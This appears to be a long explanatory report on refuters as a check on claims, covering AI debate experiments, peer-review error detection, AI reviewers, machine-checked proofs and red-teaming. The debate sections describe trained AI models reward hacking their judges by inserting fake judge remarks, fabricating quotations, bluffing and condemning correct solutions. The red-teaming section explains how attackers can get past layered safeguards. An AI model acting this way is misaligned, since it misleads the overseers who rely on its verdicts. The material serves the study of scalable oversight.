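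Guan and Hou don't think their results refute the protocol. They kept the debates short and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment didn't test whether the refuter can cope with a hidden flaw. They recommend training the refuter on clean examples until its probabilities are accurate, and adding obfuscated arguments only once ordinary training works.

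## Objections that are cheap to make and costly to check

A dishonest refuter can exploit the judge's lack of time by raising a *spurious objection*, which is either wrong or makes no difference to whether the plan works. If the judge doesn't have time to check the objection and accepts it, a sound plan loses. An obfuscated argument, by contrast, helps a dishonest claimant because the refuter can't find the flaw.

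False objections achieve nothing in the debates about circuits, because the judge can read three bits and see that the gate the refuter named is correct. They become dangerous when checking takes a long time. Suppose a refuter says that step 412 of a 1,000-step plan ignores an effect known only to specialists. The refuter can write this in a few seconds, but the judge may need an afternoon to find out whether it is true. Programmers who receive false bug reports have the same problem.

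A judge who can't check an objection can still consider how often the refuter objects to sound plans. Suppose half of all plans are flawed and the refuter objects to every flawed one. If the refuter also objects to one sound plan in ten, an objection raises the chance that the plan is flawed from 50% to 91%. If the refuter objects to every sound plan, an objection leaves the chance at 50%. A refuter who gains only by defeating plans has a reason to object to all of them.

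### A baseline with one adviser

To find out whether a refuter helps, researchers need to know how well the judge does without one. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. In the version Michael describes, the consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant picks the right answer half the time.

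Early results on debate were mixed, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about a long text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success when skilled human debaters could quote from a story the judge couldn't see, but not when GPT-4 was the debater. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models in every role and found smaller and less consistent benefits when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

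Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) report in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that human judges, who could not see the text under discussion, chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. They blame most of the wrong verdicts in debates on the debater with the correct answer, who had usually picked poor quotations.

Consultancy can also look worse than it should, because a consultant that has to defend an answer it doesn't believe will mislead the judge more often than one that can choose its answer. In *open consultancy*, the consultant works out its own answer and argues for it, so this is a harder baseline to beat.

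### When a refuter helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract logic puzzles. A strong AI model solved each problem and argued for its solution. In the debates, the same model also played a refuter, which said whether it agreed with the solution and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge saw the problem and the solution in both conditions, so the refuter couldn't help just by quoting material the judge couldn't see.

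The measure, called macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict, to see whether it had worked through the problem or only summarised what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
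|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The refuter helped on three pairings and made no real difference on the other two. Simpler instructions helped the judge do better in consultancy, which reduced the gain for the first pairing to 7.3 points.

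Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. This advantage, which people often mean when they say refuting is easier than making, didn't predict where debate would help. In the two pairings without a gain, the refuter was no better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had nothing useful to add, and its presence made the judge check less.

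Where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. So spurious objections did little harm here. When the refuters made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions and seldom invented flaws in correct ones. They also had little to gain from inventing flaws, since they were free to agree with the claimant, both sides could win, and nobody had trained them to win debates.

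A single critique provided almost all of the benefit. In 94% to 99% of cases on the three successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and the refuter's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of a refuter, but this did not close the gap.

It is hard to tell from only five pairings what makes the difference. The successful pairings also had the most capable models. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues say that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold. A judge below that threshold might also be one that doesn't check, so the two explanations may overlap.

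### Training the refuter to win

An AI system in training often finds ways to earn reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. If the reward comes from an AI judge, the system can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. A refuter might prevent this by pointing out the errors, but a refuter that also learns from the judge's verdicts may find other weaknesses in the judge to exploit.

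In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested this on competition-style maths problems. They trained one model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both claimant and refuter. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained further and voted eight times on each solution. The claimant's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the refuter's was the remaining share. In a control condition, the claimant faced the judge without a refuter.

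The claimant in the control condition soon learned to hack the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks it had written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a refuter, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the claimant's answers did not get worse after their peak. At the peak, 74.7% of answers were correct, compared with 72.6% without a refuter and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The refuter thus closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. On tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method that peaks and then declines is hard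 to use.

#### Word limits

The results depended on keeping critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the refuter wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour the longer text. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will normally lead players to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them.

Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. The claimant's solution had no limit. All three limits stopped the refuter from winning by length alone, and accuracy was similar across the runs. At 150 words, the refuter used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debates, but the claimant stayed accurate.

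The word limits also restrict honest refuters. A refuter can point out an addition error in 50 words, but may need several paragraphs to explain why an argument overlooks a case. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits prevented the refuter from explaining subtle errors, even when a longer explanation might have helped the judge. A word limit therefore makes checking easier partly by excluding the flaws that take the most work to show.

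The limits also did not make the refuter honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. It ended up behaving the same way whether it was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against the claimant. The reward explains this, because the refuter gets nothing for persuading the judge that a solution is right but gets 0.125 for winning a single vote out of eight with a quibble.

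Many of the trained refuter's objections were true, such as that the claimant had skipped a step. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex, but these quibbles seldom won most of the votes. Even a true objection could be irrelevant, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a gap can still reach the right one. To find out whether it had, the judge had to solve the problem on its own, which the debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

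Bluffing became much worse with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The refuter then routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the claimant had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Checking a quotation only requires looking back at the text, so even an objection that is easy to check can succeed if the judge doesn't check it.

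#### Learning to show a flaw

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the claimant's model fixed and trained only the refuter, with rewards based on the true answers. The refuter learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but it improved only slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the refuter to learn from them.

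#### Refuters that condemn everything

In a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that refuters learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. They trained a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters on easier maths problems, with a much smaller model as one of the judges. The refuter learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language regardless of their quality, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In debates where the refuter spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct at first and attack it in the final turn, when the claimant could no longer reply.

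The claimant's solutions still kept improving. A correct solution was likely to lose, but presumably less likely to lose than a wrong one, so the claimant had a reason to get it right. Such losses might be acceptable if people use only the solutions and throw away the debates, but they would be a serious problem if anyone relied on the verdicts.

The two experiments used different models, problems and length limits, so comparing them can't show why the judge stayed accurate in only one. But in both, the refuter was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, and it learned to object whether or not it had a good reason.

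### People as judges

People may be harder to fool than a small AI model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 507 people across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft policy and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules.

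In the basic debate experiment, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Every debate therefore contained an attack on a true statement as well as an attack on a false one. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges on the same material:

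| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. People who listened to a single consultant did not improve (51.3% to 48.8%).

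The human result is encouraging but modest. People ended less than eight points above the 50% expected from guessing, and some of the rise may be because this group happened to start unusually low. Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still fall for the false side's argument. Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges general beliefs about the topic, half of them false, to bring their starting accuracy down to about 50%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained seven and ten points, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

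People are also swayed by how an argument is presented. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or by putting more emphasis on what the judge had heard first.

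These changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They worked for whichever side used them, so they could help a refuter attack a sound plan or a claimant defend a bad one. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such rewriting is probably smaller.

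### Penalties and rebuttals

One remedy is to penalize refuters for objections that the judge rejects. Suppose a refuter gains one point if the judge accepts an objection, loses three if the judge rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. Objecting then raises the refuter's expected score only if the judge is more than 75% likely to accept the objection.

Penalizing objections that the judge rejects discourages wild ones, but the judge sometimes accepts false objections. The refuter still gains on average from a bluff that fools the judge 80% of the time. It doesn't gain from a true objection that the judge can follow only 60% of the time, so it will keep quiet about a real flaw.

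A penalty works better if someone later examines a sample of the accepted objections thoroughly. If they examine one in ten and always recognise a bluff, a penalty of more than nine points makes bluffing unprofitable, even if the judge believes every objection. True objections pass the examination, so the refuter isn't penalised for them. But this requires someone who can settle the question given enough time, and debate is most useful when no such person exists.

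Designers could also remove the refuter's incentive to object. The refuters in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could win by agreeing with a right answer, and they rarely invented flaws. Kenton and colleagues had less success in preliminary runs, where neither allowing draws nor using a refuter that did not learn during training did better than having no refuter. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that a refuter improved the claimant's accuracy but that optimising the refuter added little. If that holds more widely, designers could avoid teaching refuters to bluff by not optimising them, and would lose little accuracy.

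Letting the claimant reply helps a judge who can't spot a bluff alone. Kenton and colleagues added a rebuttal after the critique in debates with the weakened judge. The judge stayed accurate for longer and paid more attention to mathematical details. The claimant's answers became nearly as good as those from debates with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were not very instructive, and they used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the refuter.

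Neither the normal judge nor the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment gained anything from rebuttals. This makes sense if rebuttals mainly undo the damage from spurious objections, because Elasky and colleagues' refuters seldom bluffed.

Rebuttals are also useless if the judge ends the debate after hearing an objection but before hearing the answer. Michael and colleagues found that human judges often stopped after one round, or immediately after changing their minds. They suggest requiring at least one more round in either case, or paying judges more for correct verdicts.

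### Juries

Using several judges reduces the risk from one judge misunderstanding or getting tired. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect such random errors to cancel out over training. But they worry about systematic errors, such as those caused by an argument that plays on a bias most people share. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this danger.

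A jury is more accurate than a single juror only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. If the same spurious objections fool all of them, a jury of any size is right 70% of the time.

AI jurors are much closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how far votes from the same model go wrong together, on a scale from 0 (independently) to 1 (always). The figures were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Mixing models from different companies did not make the errors independent. The eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' experiment all came from one model, so combining them could reduce its random errors but not its bias toward long critiques.

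In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model. The top models made mostly the same mistakes.

Human juries looked better in Carro and colleagues' data. The accuracy of their majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the final figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

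Discussion could even reduce accuracy when all the jurors were copies of one AI model. In groups of three that had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Jurors tended to go along with the majority. When agreement was optional, a lone juror with the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone juror with the wrong view.

Discussion did raise the accuracy of mixed groups of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The jurors ran on several models and were also told to play people of different backgrounds, so either kind of variety may have caused the gain.

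The debaters in these tests argued for assigned statements and had no chance to learn what the jurors would believe. A refuter that trains against a jury can search for objections that fool most of its members at once. Carro and colleagues did not test whether diversity would protect a jury from such objections.

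## Peer review: finding errors in other people's papers

Scientific journals have relied on refuters for far longer than AI researchers have. The researchers who submit a paper are the claimants, the reviewers look for flaws, and an editor decides whether to publish. Unlike the refuters that Kenton and colleagues trained, reviewers don't get a larger reward when a paper fails, so they have less reason to invent flaws. But most reviewers work without training or reward, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, so they also have little reason to search hard.

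### Two hours a paper

A study can take its authors months or years. Reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper, or 116.9 minutes if they had taken a training course, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. The editor then reads two or three short reports and decides.

A full search for errors would often take much longer. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that checking a dense proof line by line in mathematics or theoretical computer science can take days, and that reviewers for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rarely check whole proofs. The time spent looking for errors in peer review therefore depends on how much reviewers are willing to give, and a flaw that takes a week to find will usually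 get through.

### Planted errors

Several researchers have tested reviewers by sending them papers with known errors. In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues gave reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a made-up paper with ten major errors and 13 minor ones. The roughly 200 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. That year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted. The average reviewer commented on two. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, later wrote that nobody had found more than five of the eight.

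The largest of these experiments also tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and sent them three papers during the study. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, each paper contained nine major and five minor errors, and the average number of major errors found ranged from 2.58 to 3.0. Training had only a slight effect.

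Other evidence on training is also discouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of workshops, self-study, mentoring and feedback from editors, with 616 reviewers, and found no improvement in the reports. The estimate was imprecise, so a modest benefit is still possible. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) examined 2,856 reviews that editors had rated for quality. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted who wrote good reviews.

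The number of errors the reviewers reported may understate how many they could have found. One reviewer of Smith's eight-error paper wrote to Times Higher Education that they had told the *BMJ* the paper had several fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. Since one decisive error is enough to reject a paper, a reviewer who has found three has no reason to search for the rest.

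Stopping early can't be the main explanation, though. In Baxt's experiment, the reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, while those who recommended acceptance found 17%. If reviewers missed errors mostly because they stopped looking once they had seen enough to reject the paper, those who recommended acceptance should have found more.

These papers were also much easier to reject than a paper with a single flaw. Finding 2.58 of nine errors is a rate of 29%. If a reviewer has that chance of noticing each error independently, the chance of missing all nine is about 5%. But if the paper has only one error, three independent reviewers will all miss it 36% of the time. Random spot checks are also more likely to miss a single error than to miss every one of several.

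### Flaws that nobody can point to

A reviewer can prove some errors in a paper with brief evidence that the editor can check without trusting the reviewer. The reviewer can show that a sum is wrong by adding it up again, or that a lemma is false by giving a counterexample. If the paper uses the same photograph for two different experiments, the reviewer can put the two figures side by side.

When a study's design is in doubt, there is usually nothing an editor can quickly check to settle the matter. Suppose the authors gave a sleeping pill to 200 people with insomnia, without a control group, and report that the patients slept an hour longer than in the month before. Every number in the paper may be correct. A reviewer objects that people tend to join a trial when their sleep is at its worst, so many would have improved without the pill. The authors reply that insomnia this severe rarely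 goes away within a month. To find out who is right, somebody would have to repeat the trial with a control group, which would take about as long as the original. The editor is left with two opinions, and an easy compromise is to have the authors mention the limitation and publish the paper with the flaw still in it.

Some design flaws are easy to spot. The error reviewers found most often in Schroter and colleagues' papers was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. The papers described the method, and medical reviewers know to look for this mistake.

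Omissions are harder for reviewers to notice. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Even a reviewer who notices an omission can only ask about it, because the authors may have followed the right procedure and forgotten to mention it.

### AI reviewers

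AI has made papers much easier to write. Jayaram and colleagues count 17,051 submissions to three leading AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2020 and 45,354 in 2025, and they estimate 73,883 for 2026. They can't prove that AI caused the increase, but submissions grew faster after chatbots became widely available. At three reviews per paper and two hours per review, the 2026 submissions would take about 440,000 hours to review, compared with about 100,000 in 2020.

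AI can also look for errors, and it has improved quickly at this. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPOT, a test using 83 papers whose authors had acknowledged a total of 91 errors. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error, so a reader would have to check about 16 objections for each correct one. Son and colleagues counted every unmatched objection as a false alarm. A few may have been right, though their case studies suggested that this was unlikely.

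SPOT provides little evidence about design flaws. It includes only errors that are visible in the paper itself and that someone had traced to a particular section, figure, equation or table, which favours errors that are easy to point to. Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated figures, while only two concern the set-up of an experiment.

Even errors that are easy to show can be hard to find. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, which is weaker at mathematics, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on 145 verified errors. Neither found any of the reversed trends, though one of them, Pixtral-Large, detected about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims. Giving the models the figures along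 with the text made detection worse overall.

A year after SPOT, Jayaram and colleagues tested newer systems on 29 mathematical errors from 26 of its papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them in a single pass. Their own system, the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), found 90% using the same model. PAT divides the paper into parts, uses more computation on the difficult ones, then combines the findings and checks them with web searches. In a paper on Banach spaces, the single pass accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

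Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with SPOT's original 21.1%, but that figure covers errors of every kind, and Son and colleagues also graded more strictly, so the improvement is real but smaller than it looks. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues explain elsewhere why these matter. If a model raises ten objections each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, ten runs produce about 100 objections for somebody to read, of which perhaps one is critical.

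#### A hundred errors in psychology papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) also used planted errors, but with AI systems as the reviewers. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting important information.

The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from using different models. Litvak reports that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in eight other subject areas, with a best score of 71.6%.

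All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but no system did. Litvak mentions earlier research in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had the original document for comparison.

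Finding errors with GPT-5.5 cost only about 30 cents per paper. But it made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 on each. If an editor spent two minutes checking each comment, a single paper would take about an hour and 40 minutes, nearly as long as a *BMJ* reviewer spent on a whole review. Pooling the systems would add more comments to check, since the eleven in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 in total, counting duplicates. Litvak didn't measure how many comments were wrong, and some that matched no planted error may have pointed out real problems in the original papers.

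Other evidence suggests that false alarms can be very common. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) had three open models read published articles from eight journals and judge whether each contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. Like a refuter that condemns every solution, a reviewer that finds clear errors in everything doesn't help the editor decide what to publish. These are small models, though, and the question encouraged them to find errors. Asking for the location of the error, as SPOT did, at least gives the reader something to check.

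### Feedback before submission

Authors can usually check an objection to their paper with the least effort. They know what each symbol means and why they made each choice, so they can often dismiss a mistaken objection in a minute, while an editor might need an afternoon. They also have a good reason to take a correct objection seriously, because finding an error before submission is much less embarrassing than finding it after publication.

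Jayaram and colleagues offered PAT to authors before the STOC and ICML deadlines, and it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Only the authors saw the results. In a survey afterwards, 11.6% of STOC respondents and 35.4% of ICML respondents said it had found significant gaps in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the ICML figure is higher because ICML isn't mainly a theory conference and its authors may be less rigorous about proofs. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which meant adding seven or eight pages of new material.

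The survey covers fewer than a fifth of the submissions, and authors whom the tool helped may have been more likely to answer. Still, even if nobody else found the tool useful, it would have exposed substantial gaps in more than 250 papers.

The feedback contained many mistakes. Only 55.8% of the STOC respondents and 64.8% of the ICML respondents said it was mostly or entirely factual, and one of the most common complaints was that PAT marked correct proofs as wrong. Yet more than 90% of each group found the feedback very or mostly helpful. A false alarm at this stage wastes some of the authors' time, but in a reviewer's report it could get the paper rejected.

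PAT can help with missing evidence too. Among the ICML respondents, 31% ran new experiments because of its comments. These respondents themselves did the work that would settle the objection, as the sleeping-pill researchers would have done by adding a control group before they started their trial.

Reviewers also use AI, often without permission. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by the company Pangram that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules. An AI review may add very little if the authors have already run the same model on their paper, because Litvak's repeated runs found no new errors. A human reviewer, or at least a different model, would be more useful.

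### Judging research plans

A reviewer of a finished study can at least look at the results, but a proposed study has none, so an objection to it is a prediction about what would happen if someone carried out the plan.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had a model write 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

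At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair shared that preference only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

The final test consists of 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts choose the same proposal 77% of the time. They based this estimate on scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher, and the two scores for a pair often came from different people. Agreement was 83% when a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the pairs had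 such a researcher.

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the expert on 60% of the pairs, more than any other model. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

The models struggled partly because they focused on the wrong things. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed, and the models often focused on how well it did so, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score is 60%, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping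 the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

A reader who commented on *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal (roughly six of reading and four of discussion) was too little for the researchers to form a considered opinion, and that the models could have used more time and a web search. A harder problem is that nobody carried out the proposals. A model that disagrees with the experts may occasionally be right, and the test would count it as wrong. Initial agreement was also low, so we shouldn't put too much weight on the experts' view of any one pair.

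Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, instead used judgements from actual peer review. They reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Models tended to be too optimistic about the proposals, according to the paper's summary. The models that saw clear errors everywhere had the opposite problem, so a model's readiness to object may depend a good deal on the question it is asked. However, the reviewers had seen the finished papers, which included information that the proposals may not contain.

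### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, authors can take over from reviewers nearly all the work of showing that a proof has no errors. They write the proof in a language that a proof-checking program such as Lean can read, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Reviewers of an accepted proof don't have to look for false steps.

When reviewers can't finish checking a proof, the burden of showing that it is correct can return to the claimant, as happened with Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. A panel of 12 reviewers spent years on it before running out of energy. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but that they couldn't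 check everything. Hales then started a project to write out the whole proof for a proof-checking program, which a large team finished in 2014.

For a long time, few authors were willing to do this much extra work. AI is reducing the work, and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had a machine-checked version within about a day. If this continues, a journal could reasonably ask for such a version whenever a proof is too long for its reviewers to read.

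Somebody still has to read the statement that the program has checked. Suppose an author wants to formalise the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and writes that there is a polynomial map with the same Jacobian determinant everywhere and no inverse, but forgets to say that the determinant must not be zero. The map that sends every point to (0, 0, 0) satisfies this statement, because its determinant is zero everywhere and it has no inverse. The program would accept the proof, though the result is trivial.

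Definitions can cause the same trouble less visibly. In Lean's main library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something the textbook's author didn't intend. The reader also has to check that the proof doesn't assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so unproved assumptions are easy to spot if the author added them as axioms. The list doesn't include assumptions written into the theorem's statement, so the reader has to notice those in the statement itself.

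The work of checking therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and no longer on the length of the proof. For the Jacobian counterexample, the statement and definitions take a few lines. For a theorem in a specialised field, the definitions may fill many pages, and only an expert can say whether they capture the usual meaning. The program also can't determine whether the theorem is new or worth publishing.

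Most of science has nothing comparable. If psychologists share their data and code, a program can repeat their calculations, but it can't establish that their questionnaire measures anxiety. Journals can still move part of the burden to authors by making them answer a fixed list of questions, including whether they have reported every measure and exclusion. Litvak's deletion of the statement would then leave an empty box on the form, which an editor could notice without knowing any psychology. Authors can still lie on the form, and two hours of review would seldom reveal it.

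## Red-teaming: one working attack against a whole defence

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people who run it, to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Companies hire red teams to break into their networks, and AI developers ask them to make a model do things its safeguards should prevent. The developer who says the defence holds is the claimant, and the red team is the refuter. A red team can usually test its objection by attacking the system, whereas peer reviewers who doubt a study's design can often only state their doubts.

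### Having to succeed only once

People in security often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. The best-known version came from the Irish Republican Army, which told the British government "we only have to be lucky once" after its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher at a Brighton hotel in 1984.

Logically, the saying that an attacker has to succeed only once is an example of Popper's asymmetry, because "the defence holds" is a universal claim that one successful attack refutes. But people usually quote the saying as a prediction that attackers will win, which doesn't follow from the logic. The prediction also requires that attackers have many entry points, can keep trying with little effort, and lose nothing when caught.

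Suppose a company has 100 servers that anyone on the internet can reach, and each is 99% likely to be secure, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are secure is only 37%. If the company can manage with ten such servers, each still 99% likely to be secure, the chance rises to 90%.

Repeated attempts work in a similar way. An attack that succeeds one time in 1,000 has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts, and more than 99% in 5,000. But if the defender notices one failed attempt in 20 and then shuts the attacker out for good, the attacker's overall chance of success drops to about 2%, however many attempts they plan to make. A burglar who is caught also risks prison, whereas a person who tries forbidden requests on a chatbot usually risks only the account, and can open another.

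Layered defences can reverse the saying, because the attacker has to get past every safeguard and the defender needs only one to work. If four safeguards each independently stop nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past them all. This protection is much weaker if the attacker can see which safeguard stopped an attempt. They can then work on one safeguard at a time and keep whatever got them past the earlier ones, which takes about ten attempts for each, or 40 in total. The protection is also weaker if the same trick defeats several safeguards.

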